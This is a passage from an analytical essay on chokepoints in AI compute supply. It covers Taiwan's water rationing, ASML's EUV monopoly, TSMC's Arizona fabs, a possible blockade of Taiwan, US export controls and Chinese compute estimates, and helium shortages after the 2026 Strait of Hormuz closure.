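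The government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers. It shut off household water in some districts for two days a week and told large industrial users there to use 15 percent less. TSMC hired water trucks and reused more of its own water, and it reported no lost production. The rain returned in late May and June.

Recycling made this manageable. A fab that needs *W* litres of process water and recycles a share *r* draws only *W*(1 − *r*) from outside. TSMC was already recycling about 87 percent, so it used nearly eight litres for each litre it drew. To absorb a 15 percent cut in supply, it needed to recycle only about 89 percent, though the last few points are the hardest because the remaining water is the dirtiest. The company has since added its own treatment plants.

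Taiwan didn't have enough water for everyone, so its government decided who would go without, and farmers lost more than the fabs did. This is close to what Febvre meant by choosing among possibilities.

### How ASML came to be alone in EUV

Philips also helped create ASML. Its research laboratory had built a machine that printed a pattern on one part of a wafer, moved along and printed it again. In 1984 Philips put this work into a joint venture with ASM International, a smaller Dutch equipment maker, and the new company started in temporary buildings beside a Philips office. Japan's Nikon and Canon, then the leaders in lithography, made most of their components themselves. ASML could not afford to, so it bought its lenses from Carl Zeiss in Germany and concentrated on making other companies' parts work together. TSMC, in which Philips held shares, became one of ASML's first large customers.

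The science behind EUV mostly came from elsewhere. Researchers in Japan and the United States began experimenting in the 1980s, and American nuclear weapons laboratories had useful experience with mirrors and hot plasmas. In 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel agreed to pay about $250 million for development at three national laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. The group needed a company to build the machines, but the American lithography firms were weak by then, and officials in Washington did not want to hand the technology to Nikon. The officials let ASML join on the condition that it do part of the work and buy some components in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last large American lithography company.

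Turning the science into a product took almost two more decades, mainly because so little of the light reaches the wafer. Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of it. The light bounces about eleven times in the machine, counting the patterned mask, which is also a mirror, so only about 0.7¹¹, or 2 percent, is left. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, and for years it was too dim to print wafers at a useful speed. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that was developing the source. Trumpf, a German company, supplies the source's laser.

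ASML's customers helped fund the long development of EUV lithography. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought 23 percent of the company for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research. Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV by then. Samsung began mass production with it in 2018 and TSMC in 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments.

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines came from political and business decisions, not Dutch geography. If Washington had trusted Nikon, or if an American firm had been stronger, the monopoly could easily have ended up in Japan or California. The decisions still gave two governments a say over the machines. The Netherlands licenses their export, and the United States has a say because they contain American parts. At Washington's urging, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

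EUV machines can be shipped, but ASML's thousands of suppliers would be far harder to move. VerWey quotes ASML's description of a delivery that took 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML's monopoly matters more for standard EUV machines than for its newest model, High-NA. 张 reports that TSMC will not adopt High-NA until 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the costs to suit mass production.

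### TSMC in the Arizona desert

If lithography machines can be shipped abroad, fabs might also be built elsewhere. In 2020, TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix, Arizona. The plan has since grown to $265 billion, for ten fabs and two packaging plants. Process names such as N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14 label successive generations and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip.

| Arizona fab | Process | State in late 2026 |
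|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building finished; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 or later | Site preparation under way in July |
| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December; no production date |

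The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The equipment dates and the information on the fourth site come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). At the December ceremony, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but TSMC clarified that the figure was still $265 billion.

TSMC's first Arizona fab began production in late 2024, the year the company had promised, although in 2023 it had said that a shortage of skilled installers would delay production until 2025. The second fab is now due about a year late. TSMC (2022) planned to start 3-nanometre production there in 2026, then moved the date to 2028. In January it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

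Construction of the first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, about twice as long as the average in Taiwan. VerWey found that between 2010 and 2020 new fabs took an average of 642 days from the start of construction to production in Taiwan and 918 days in the United States. The comparison with Taiwan's average is a little unfair because it includes small and simple fabs. Very large fabs there took 731 days.

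VerWey blames part of the American delay on permitting, which a government can change. Skill may be harder to import, but City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that the first fab's yields are on par with Taiwan's. TSMC achieved this partly by sending staff from Taiwan, who made up about half of its 2,200 Arizona employees in 2024. The fab also used a process that TSMC's engineers had already mastered in Taiwan, so its yields don't show that Arizona could develop a new one.

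Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States have fallen. In 2022 Chang put it at 50 percent, based on TSMC's long experience with a small fab in Washington State. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10 percent more, and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said the company would pay between 5 and 20 percent more for chips made there. Machines account for much of the expense and cost about the same everywhere. Buildings cost several times as much in Arizona, but a company can spread that cost over decades.

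TSMC's finance chief expects overseas fabs, including those in Japan, to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, according to the market research firm TrendForce. With a margin of 66 percent, TSMC can afford the reduction.

A premium of this size would hardly affect who leads in AI. If the largest site's compute doubles every seven months, as assumed earlier, a developer that paid 20 percent more for all its compute would fall about two months behind. The real delay would be much shorter, because wafers are only a small part of an accelerator's price.

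Phoenix gets about 190 millimetres of rain a year, less than a tenth of what Taiwan gets, and VerWey cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day. That is a lot for a factory, but it would irrigate only about 930 acres of alfalfa, a common crop in Arizona, at six acre-feet per acre a year. TSMC's own site is larger than that, at more than 1,100 acres. TSMC expects to finish a reclamation plant there in 2028 to recycle at least 90 percent of its water. If the five million gallons is the amount that passes through the fab, the fab would then draw about half a million gallons a day from outside. Ten fabs will need much more, but Phoenix can supply a fab if it is willing to take some water from other users, as Taiwan did.

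### What still goes back to Taiwan

The Arizona fab now makes processors for Nvidia's leading accelerators and is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year. The Nvidia processors still have to be packaged with their memory. The packaging plant sets the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC calls this CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to the trade publisher I-Connect007, each of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators joins two processors and eight stacks of HBM in this way.

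In July, the first GB300 processors made in Arizona still had to be flown to Taiwan for this step, according to a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times cited by Saleem (2026) in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. The memory also comes from Asia. A finished accelerator may then return across the Pacific to Texas, where Foxconn has built a server factory.

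Companies moved packaging out of the United States decades ago partly because it was the simple, cheap end of the industry. It is no longer simple. 张 reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and Wei said he thought no other company could do that.

TSMC began early construction of its own packaging plant in Arizona this year. The American packaging company Amkor is building another nearby, which I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. In June the two companies signed a ten-year agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC took four and a half years from the 2020 announcement to make advanced chips in Arizona, and if those dates hold, it will have taken seven or eight to turn them into AI accelerators there.

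TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan, where sugarcane fields in a town of 40,000 people in Chiayi county are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases, as *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes. 张 reports that TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Even after all the announced Arizona fabs open, they will have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below, according to City of Phoenix.

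TSMC's other overseas sites matter less for AI. It is building a fab in Dresden, Germany, that will use much older processes, mostly to make chips for carmakers and industry. Its site in Kumamoto, Japan, also makes older chips, though a second fab there will add 3-nanometre production.

Taiwan's government wants to keep the best technology at home, and it said in late 2025 that TSMC's overseas fabs should stay two generations behind. The American government wants that technology in the United States. The two sides signed a memorandum in January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. The United States agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent (Yee 2026, *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*). Taiwanese companies pledged at least $250 billion of direct investment, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion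 U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes a further $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. The agreement also commits Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones, though Yee finds it unclear how much that requires.

The memorandum's chip terms reward companies for building in the United States. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab there, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the separate American tariff on semiconductors. After the fab opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If the company then ran the fab at full capacity and imported its whole allowance, 60 percent of the combined total would still be made abroad. The terms therefore shift production toward the United States while allowing it to keep relying on Taiwan.

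### Two chokepoints and no frontier model

Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has come close to building a frontier model. Taiwan's public effort, TAIDE, adapts open models from the American company Meta to Taiwanese language and culture. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to a national model called GPT-NL, less than a two-thousandth of the capital cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene. In 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral.

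Taiwan has the money to build frontier AI. TSMC's investment this year would pay for two data centers like the one in Abilene, but the company spends it on fabs because its business is making chips for other companies. It does not own the designs it prints for Nvidia and Google, so it cannot simply keep the chips. If Taiwan's government seized them, it would still need Korean memory, a gigawatt of spare electricity on an island that imports its fuel, and a team that knew how to train a large model. It would also lose the customers who pay for the next generation of fabs.

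### What a blockade would do

China claims Taiwan and could try to cut it off by sea and air. Fuel would probably run out first. For *Lights Out?* (2025), Mark Cancian and his colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran 26 war games of a blockade. They estimated that Taiwan's natural gas would last about ten days, its coal about seven weeks and its oil about twenty weeks. If no fuel got through, electricity generation would fall to about a fifth of normal and manufacturing would stop. These figures assume a complete blockade that nobody breaks, and rationing and escorted convoys would help a good deal. The fabs could fail sooner, because a power cut can ruin wafers that have already spent months in production.

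Estimates of the economic damage vary with what they include. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity a year at risk. The estimate assumed that all of its trade would stop, and left out sanctions, military escalation and most knock-on effects. The largest item, up to $1.6 trillion, was the lost revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips. Revenue includes the cost of parts, so this figure overstates the loss to national income.

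In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by about 5 percent in the first year, and that a war would cut it by about 10 percent, or $10 trillion. Its blockade estimate includes a financial shock and steep tariffs between China and American allies, which Rhodium left out. Both estimates predate most of the AI boom, so they probably understate how much now depends on these chips.

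Neither estimate covers frontier models. Data centers that already have their chips would keep running, and accelerators in warehouses or on ships would continue to arrive for some months. After that, growth would mostly stop. At the recent pace, the largest site would have grown about 3.3 times in a year, so a year-long blockade would leave it with less than a third of its planned compute.

American developers would lose the most because they buy most of the new accelerators, but they would also keep the largest existing stock. China makes some of its own accelerators, so its compute gap with the United States would probably narrow, though a war or sanctions could also disrupt Chinese production. A pause for everyone would not necessarily push any state past the twelve-month line.

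A long blockade could cut off the supply of new AI accelerators, depending on how quickly other countries could replace Taiwan's packaging. TSMC's Phoenix fab could keep making N4 processors as long as its materials and spare parts lasted, but neither TSMC's nor Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona is open. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but with a different method, so Nvidia would have to redesign its accelerators for that method and test them again before shipping any.

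## China: building AI under chip and machine controls

China has nearly everything on Marshall's list of what helps a state become an AI power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares its AI industry layer by layer with that of the G7 countries and their partners. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials, ahead in energy, level in AI models, and well behind in chips and cloud computing. Foreign governments have worked since 2019 to keep it behind in both. If a man-made chokepoint can keep a state with ample electricity, minerals and engineers from building frontier AI, the effect should be visible in China.

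### Seven years of controls

The first sale to be blocked was of an EUV machine that SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government had issued an export licence, but American officials lobbied against the sale, and the licence lapsed in 2019 before the machine shipped.

Washington then targeted Huawei, which sells phones and network equipment and designs chips, including the Ascend line of AI accelerators. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that suppliers may not serve without a licence. Huawei could still send its designs to TSMC, so in 2020 the department extended the restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign fabs make with American equipment, which practically every advanced fab uses. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and the department added SMIC to the list in December.

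In October 2022 the controls widened to the whole country. In *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) described new licence requirements for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rule covered chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the speed of its best chips but had slower links between chips.

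A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended those sales with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test for links between chips and judged chips on their computing performance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the rule also applied to any company headquartered in a country under an American arms embargo, wherever it took delivery.

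The Netherlands and Japan had meanwhile begun to require licences for some older lithography machines too. Chinese chipmakers bought what they could, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. That December, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls.

The US then loosened its policy on finished chips. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but faster memory. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December the administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

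The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American users have received, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users. China has responded to several American measures by limiting its mineral exports.

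### The rule of November 2026

By 2026 the easiest legal way for Chinese companies to get around the controls was to rent accelerators abroad. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive an accelerator in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same accelerator and rent the Chinese company remote access to it.

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which is already in force, though the department can still revise it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds at once and takes public comments afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 19 November and that comments close on 19 January 2027. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026),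 quoting the Wall Street Journal, incorrectly calls it a "proposed rule".

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data center if they know that it will supply "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold.

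That limit is low for a developer that wants to train a large model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which would be nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips, but it cannot get around the limit by combining small rentals, because the bureau counts data centers together if they share work as a single system.

The rule leaves out commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Data centers that were already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". The rule does not ban rental outright, since the bureau will review applications one by one.

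A separate rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Exporters are exempt if the buyer's ultimate parent company is American and they file reports. They can therefore keep supplying an American cloud company's sites in Johor without a licence, but need one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

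The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign fabs. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and Chinese designers now have fewer ways to help them do so. The presumption dates from January 2025, after TSMC found that processors it had made for another Chinese company were in Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate that there were more than two million of these processors.

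Suppliers reacted before the bureau had decided on any licences. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. However, Nanos et al. point out that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

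### Four sources of compute

Chinese developers use domestic chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Huawei is the main domestic supplier. According to Cottier and Bye, it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, these chips equal about 0.9 million H100s, less than OpenAI's Abilene campus alone.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its size for Epoch AI by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and estimating how much heat they could remove. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips and a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running, based partly on water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They then used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips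 would have been available for each building, and arrived at a total of about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips.

This gives Horinger an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put that at about 7 percent of Colossus 2, but the share is between 5 and 6 percent using the newer figure for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's ranking of sites. Cottier and Bye think that only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and that Horinger will stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

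Weaker chips need more power for the same computing capacity. If the four buildings are equally large, the three in operation have about 215 megawatts and deliver about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US*, present its growing electricity supply as its one advantage. China also has many data centers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a far smaller gap than the one in AI chips.

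Licensed chip imports matter less than the attention they get suggests. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s to Chinese customers in 2024. Counting each as 15 percent of an H100, that is only 150,000 H100-equivalents, though the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this figure suggests. The H200 could have made a big difference, but Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers have been avoiding American chips even where licences exist. Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20.

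Smuggling is larger and harder to measure, so Epoch AI's estimate spans a wide range. Nanos and his colleagues say more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100-equivalents at the first Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or about 1.8 million at Colossus 2's efficiency.

In public trade data, China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending it. Much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server full of top AI chips. Nanos and his colleagues count at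 least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be around 220,000 chips.

The fourth source, remote access, was growing fastest when the November rule arrived. In October, ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, relayed a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies would have about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud capacity in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule puts most of that growth in doubt. On 23 November the Commerce Department also added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Megaspeed's listing had stalled for months, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

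Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and rented chips total very roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of which come from American-designed chips. China's own statistics are in the same range as the estimate for chips inside the country. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives the official total as 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If officials count 16-bit operations, as is usual in China, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s.

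### What limits Chinese chipmaking

James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a draft plan for a national network of AI data centers that would run on 80 percent domestic chips, and doubts that Chinese fabs can make enough of them by 2028. Hart reports an official target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030. Reaching it from June's level requires growth of about 40 percent a year, far below the pace of the past year.

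Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the total computing power of Huawei's output will be about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Other estimates of the gap are larger. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Nvidia the equivalent of 6.89 million, at least 43 times as much.

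The lack of EUV lithography is the cause that is hardest to overcome. SMIC has to use older machines, though it got further with them than many people expected. In August 2023, three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. But SMIC still can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC can, and Somala and Bye estimate that density alone gives Nvidia about a twofold advantage.

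China is trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could produce the light but had not yet made working chips. Somala and Bye think domestic advanced lithography probably won't arrive until after 2030. If they are right, replacing this one machine will have taken more than a decade from 2019, when the Dutch licence lapsed. That is over twice the five years that counted as "quick" in the comparison of theories.

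Printing one layer several times also lowers the yield. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20 percent a year before. An Ascend processor measures about 6.7 square centimetres, so by the earlier yield formula, a 40 percent yield implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If SMIC reduced that to 0.05, 71 percent of the chips would work, and it would get nearly twice as many working chips from the same wafers.

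Memory may be the tighter limit for now. In *Escape Velocity*, the analyst firm Futurum argues that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's Ascend shipments more than processors do. Each 910C needs eight HBM stacks, so 1.5 million 910Cs would need 12 million. Chinese companies stockpiled Korean HBM before the December 2024 rule, but that supply will run out. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is now shipping the kind of HBM that SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024, and Futurum considers CXMT one product generation behind. If that is right, memory will stop being a major obstacle well before lithography does.

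Huawei is also trying to get more performance from the transistors it has. It plans to make larger chips, though these are more likely to contain defects, and to use shorter numbers in arithmetic so that the same silicon can do more operations. It also plans to stack processors on top of each other, but Somala and Bye don't expect this in Ascends until 2030, two years after Nvidia. One planned Huawei system joins 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 in one rack. Because Nvidia will also be improving, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030 in both chip speed and the compute it produces.

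### From a gap to a delay

Rhodium Group estimates the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese firms anywhere, under two possible American policies. With strict enforcement against smuggling and rental, and an end to H200 licences, the gap would double from 6x to 12x in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17x if China's chip production grows slowly, or fall to 5x if production grows quickly.

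The alternative is a transactional policy, in which Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under this policy, the gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and falls to 5x or 3x by 2030, again depending on Chinese production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

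The method that earlier turned a higher price of compute into a lag in months also works for a compute gap, at any rate of growth. If compute grows by a factor *g* every year in both countries and the leader has *G* times as much, then

delay = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*) years

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, a 7x gap means a delay of 14.5 months and a 12x gap means 18.5 months. The earlier calculations used the seven-month doubling time of the largest sites, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year, so they gave longer delays for the same gaps.

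| Gap | When | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | Before stricter enforcement | 13 months | 18 months |
| 7x | 2027, transactional policy | 14.5 months | 20 months |
| 12x | 2027, strict enforcement | 18.5 months | 25 months |
| 3x | 2030, transactional, fast Chinese production | 8 months | 11 months |
| 5x | 2030, transactional with slow production, or strict with fast | 12 months | 16 months |
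| 17x | 2030, strict, slow Chinese production | 21 months | 29 months |

On hardware alone, China should already trail by just over twelve months, but its best models have trailed by seven months on average, and by four on some recent measures. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts it at three to six. At fivefold annual growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.6x. Something other than hardware makes up the remaining factor of 2.3.

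### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese developers have partly offset the chip controls with efficient training methods. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one word, so each training step takes far less arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote its own low-level code to work around the slow links between its H800 chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments, staff and the cost of owning the chips. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

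More efficient methods help Chinese developers close the gap with American developers only while the Americans lack methods as good. American developers have their own, which they mostly keep secret, and they can read the ones DeepSeek publishes. But a follower does save compute by knowing which approaches have already worked.

Distillation probably matters more, since it lets a developer benefit from the compute used to train a stronger model without owning those chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has since lobbied for tighter controls on chips and distillation, but distillation is so widespread that few people dispute that it happens. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight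 model, revived the argument this summer. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) is one of several calls for Washington to act on distillation. No one knows how much distillation has narrowed China's seven-month lag, and a reliable estimate would change much of this section.

The formula also compares total stocks, whereas a model comes out of one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than an individual run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs of the generation before the H100. Horinger has roughly ten times as much compute as those GPUs. A country with a sixth of its rival's chips can still gather enough for one big run, but the shortage limits how many experiments its researchers can try and how many customers it can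 serve.

Concentration would hardly help Chinese developers, though, if they trained only on domestic sites. Horinger is further behind Colossus 2 than China is behind the United States, and a 14-fold gap between sites would mean a delay of about 20 months. Rented clusters of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia are a likelier explanation. That would make the November rule matter more than its share of total compute suggests.

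Timing accounts for some of the difference too, since the models of late 2026 trained on chips that arrived months earlier.

These offsets are now worth about six months, the difference between the 13-month delay in hardware and the 7-month lag in models. If that continues, strict enforcement would put Chinese models about 12 months behind in 2027, right at the line. By 2030 they would be nearly 15 months behind if Chinese chip production grows slowly. The transactional policy would leave them about 8 months behind at the peak. These estimates are rough, and the offsets may well shrink because American developers are also trying to block distillation. The commentator Michael Parekh says the November measures close all three of China's American sources at once, and he expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months.

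### Do the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls point first to the size of China's chip shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its compute would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. RAND thinks the controls have substantially slowed China, even though officials took months to act on warnings that chips were still getting through.

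It is less clear how much of the gap the controls caused. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without sanctions, and that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Multiplying the two factors gives a gap of 6.4x, close to Rhodium Group's figure. At fivefold annual growth, the higher price accounts for about three and a half months of delay and the lower spending for about ten.

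Some of the lower spending must come from the controls, since companies can't buy chips that aren't for sale. But Chinese companies also have less to spend. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years against the controls on the grounds that they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little use for Huawei's Ascend chips, which were slower than Nvidia's and had worse software. Now they have to make the Ascend work, and each customer that does so finds faults, writes software and helps pay for the next generation. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. At about half an H100 each, they would provide about as much compute as Horinger. Opponents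 of the controls such as Huang would rather keep China dependent on American compute, which Washington could then threaten to withdraw.

I find this the weaker argument for the next few years, because Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can supply. A lack of machines and memory limits their output, and selling China more H200s would not delay SMIC in getting an EUV machine. Beijing also began funding a domestic chip industry in 2014, well before the first refusal, with a national investment fund of about $20 billion. It has continued to discourage purchases of American chips since Washington began allowing them.

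The Institute for Progress gives two readings of that discouragement. If Beijing means it, selling advanced chips could in theory take business away from Huawei and slow the domestic industry. If Beijing is bargaining for something better, selling them gives away the main American advantage. The two readings support opposite policies, and the few H200s that seem to have been sold don't show which is right.

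Huang's argument gets stronger over a longer period. Rhodium Group's strict scenario ends with a gap of 17x or 5x, depending almost entirely on Chinese production, and 5x is no better for the United States than the worse Chinese outcome under the transactional policy. If the controls themselves cause the faster production, strict enforcement will have widened the gap for a few years but created a competitor that no longer needs American chips. Whether the controls can do that depends largely on the Shenzhen machine.

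## The Strait of Hormuz in 2026: chipmaking without Qatari helium and gas

Governments created the chokepoints that China faces, but the Strait of Hormuz, which a war closed in 2026, is a geographic one of the kind Mahan wrote about. It runs between Iran and Oman and is about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Before the war, ships carried about a fifth of the world's trade in oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) through it. Qatar sends almost all its LNG that way. Its gas plants also extract helium, which fabs need and which cannot be manufactured.

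The Hormuz disruption is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers, because chipmakers had no say in its timing and were not its target. But the experiment isn't clean, since demand for AI chips was rising steeply in the same months and would have lifted chipmakers' revenue anyway.

### From closure to partial reopening

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and traffic through the strait nearly stopped. Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar makes its LNG and helium, and state-owned QatarEnergy had halted production there by 2 March. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that QatarEnergy found extensive damage and cut its forecast of annual helium exports by 14 percent. That cut equals only about 5 percent of world output, and most of the shortage came from the idle plant and the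 closed strait.

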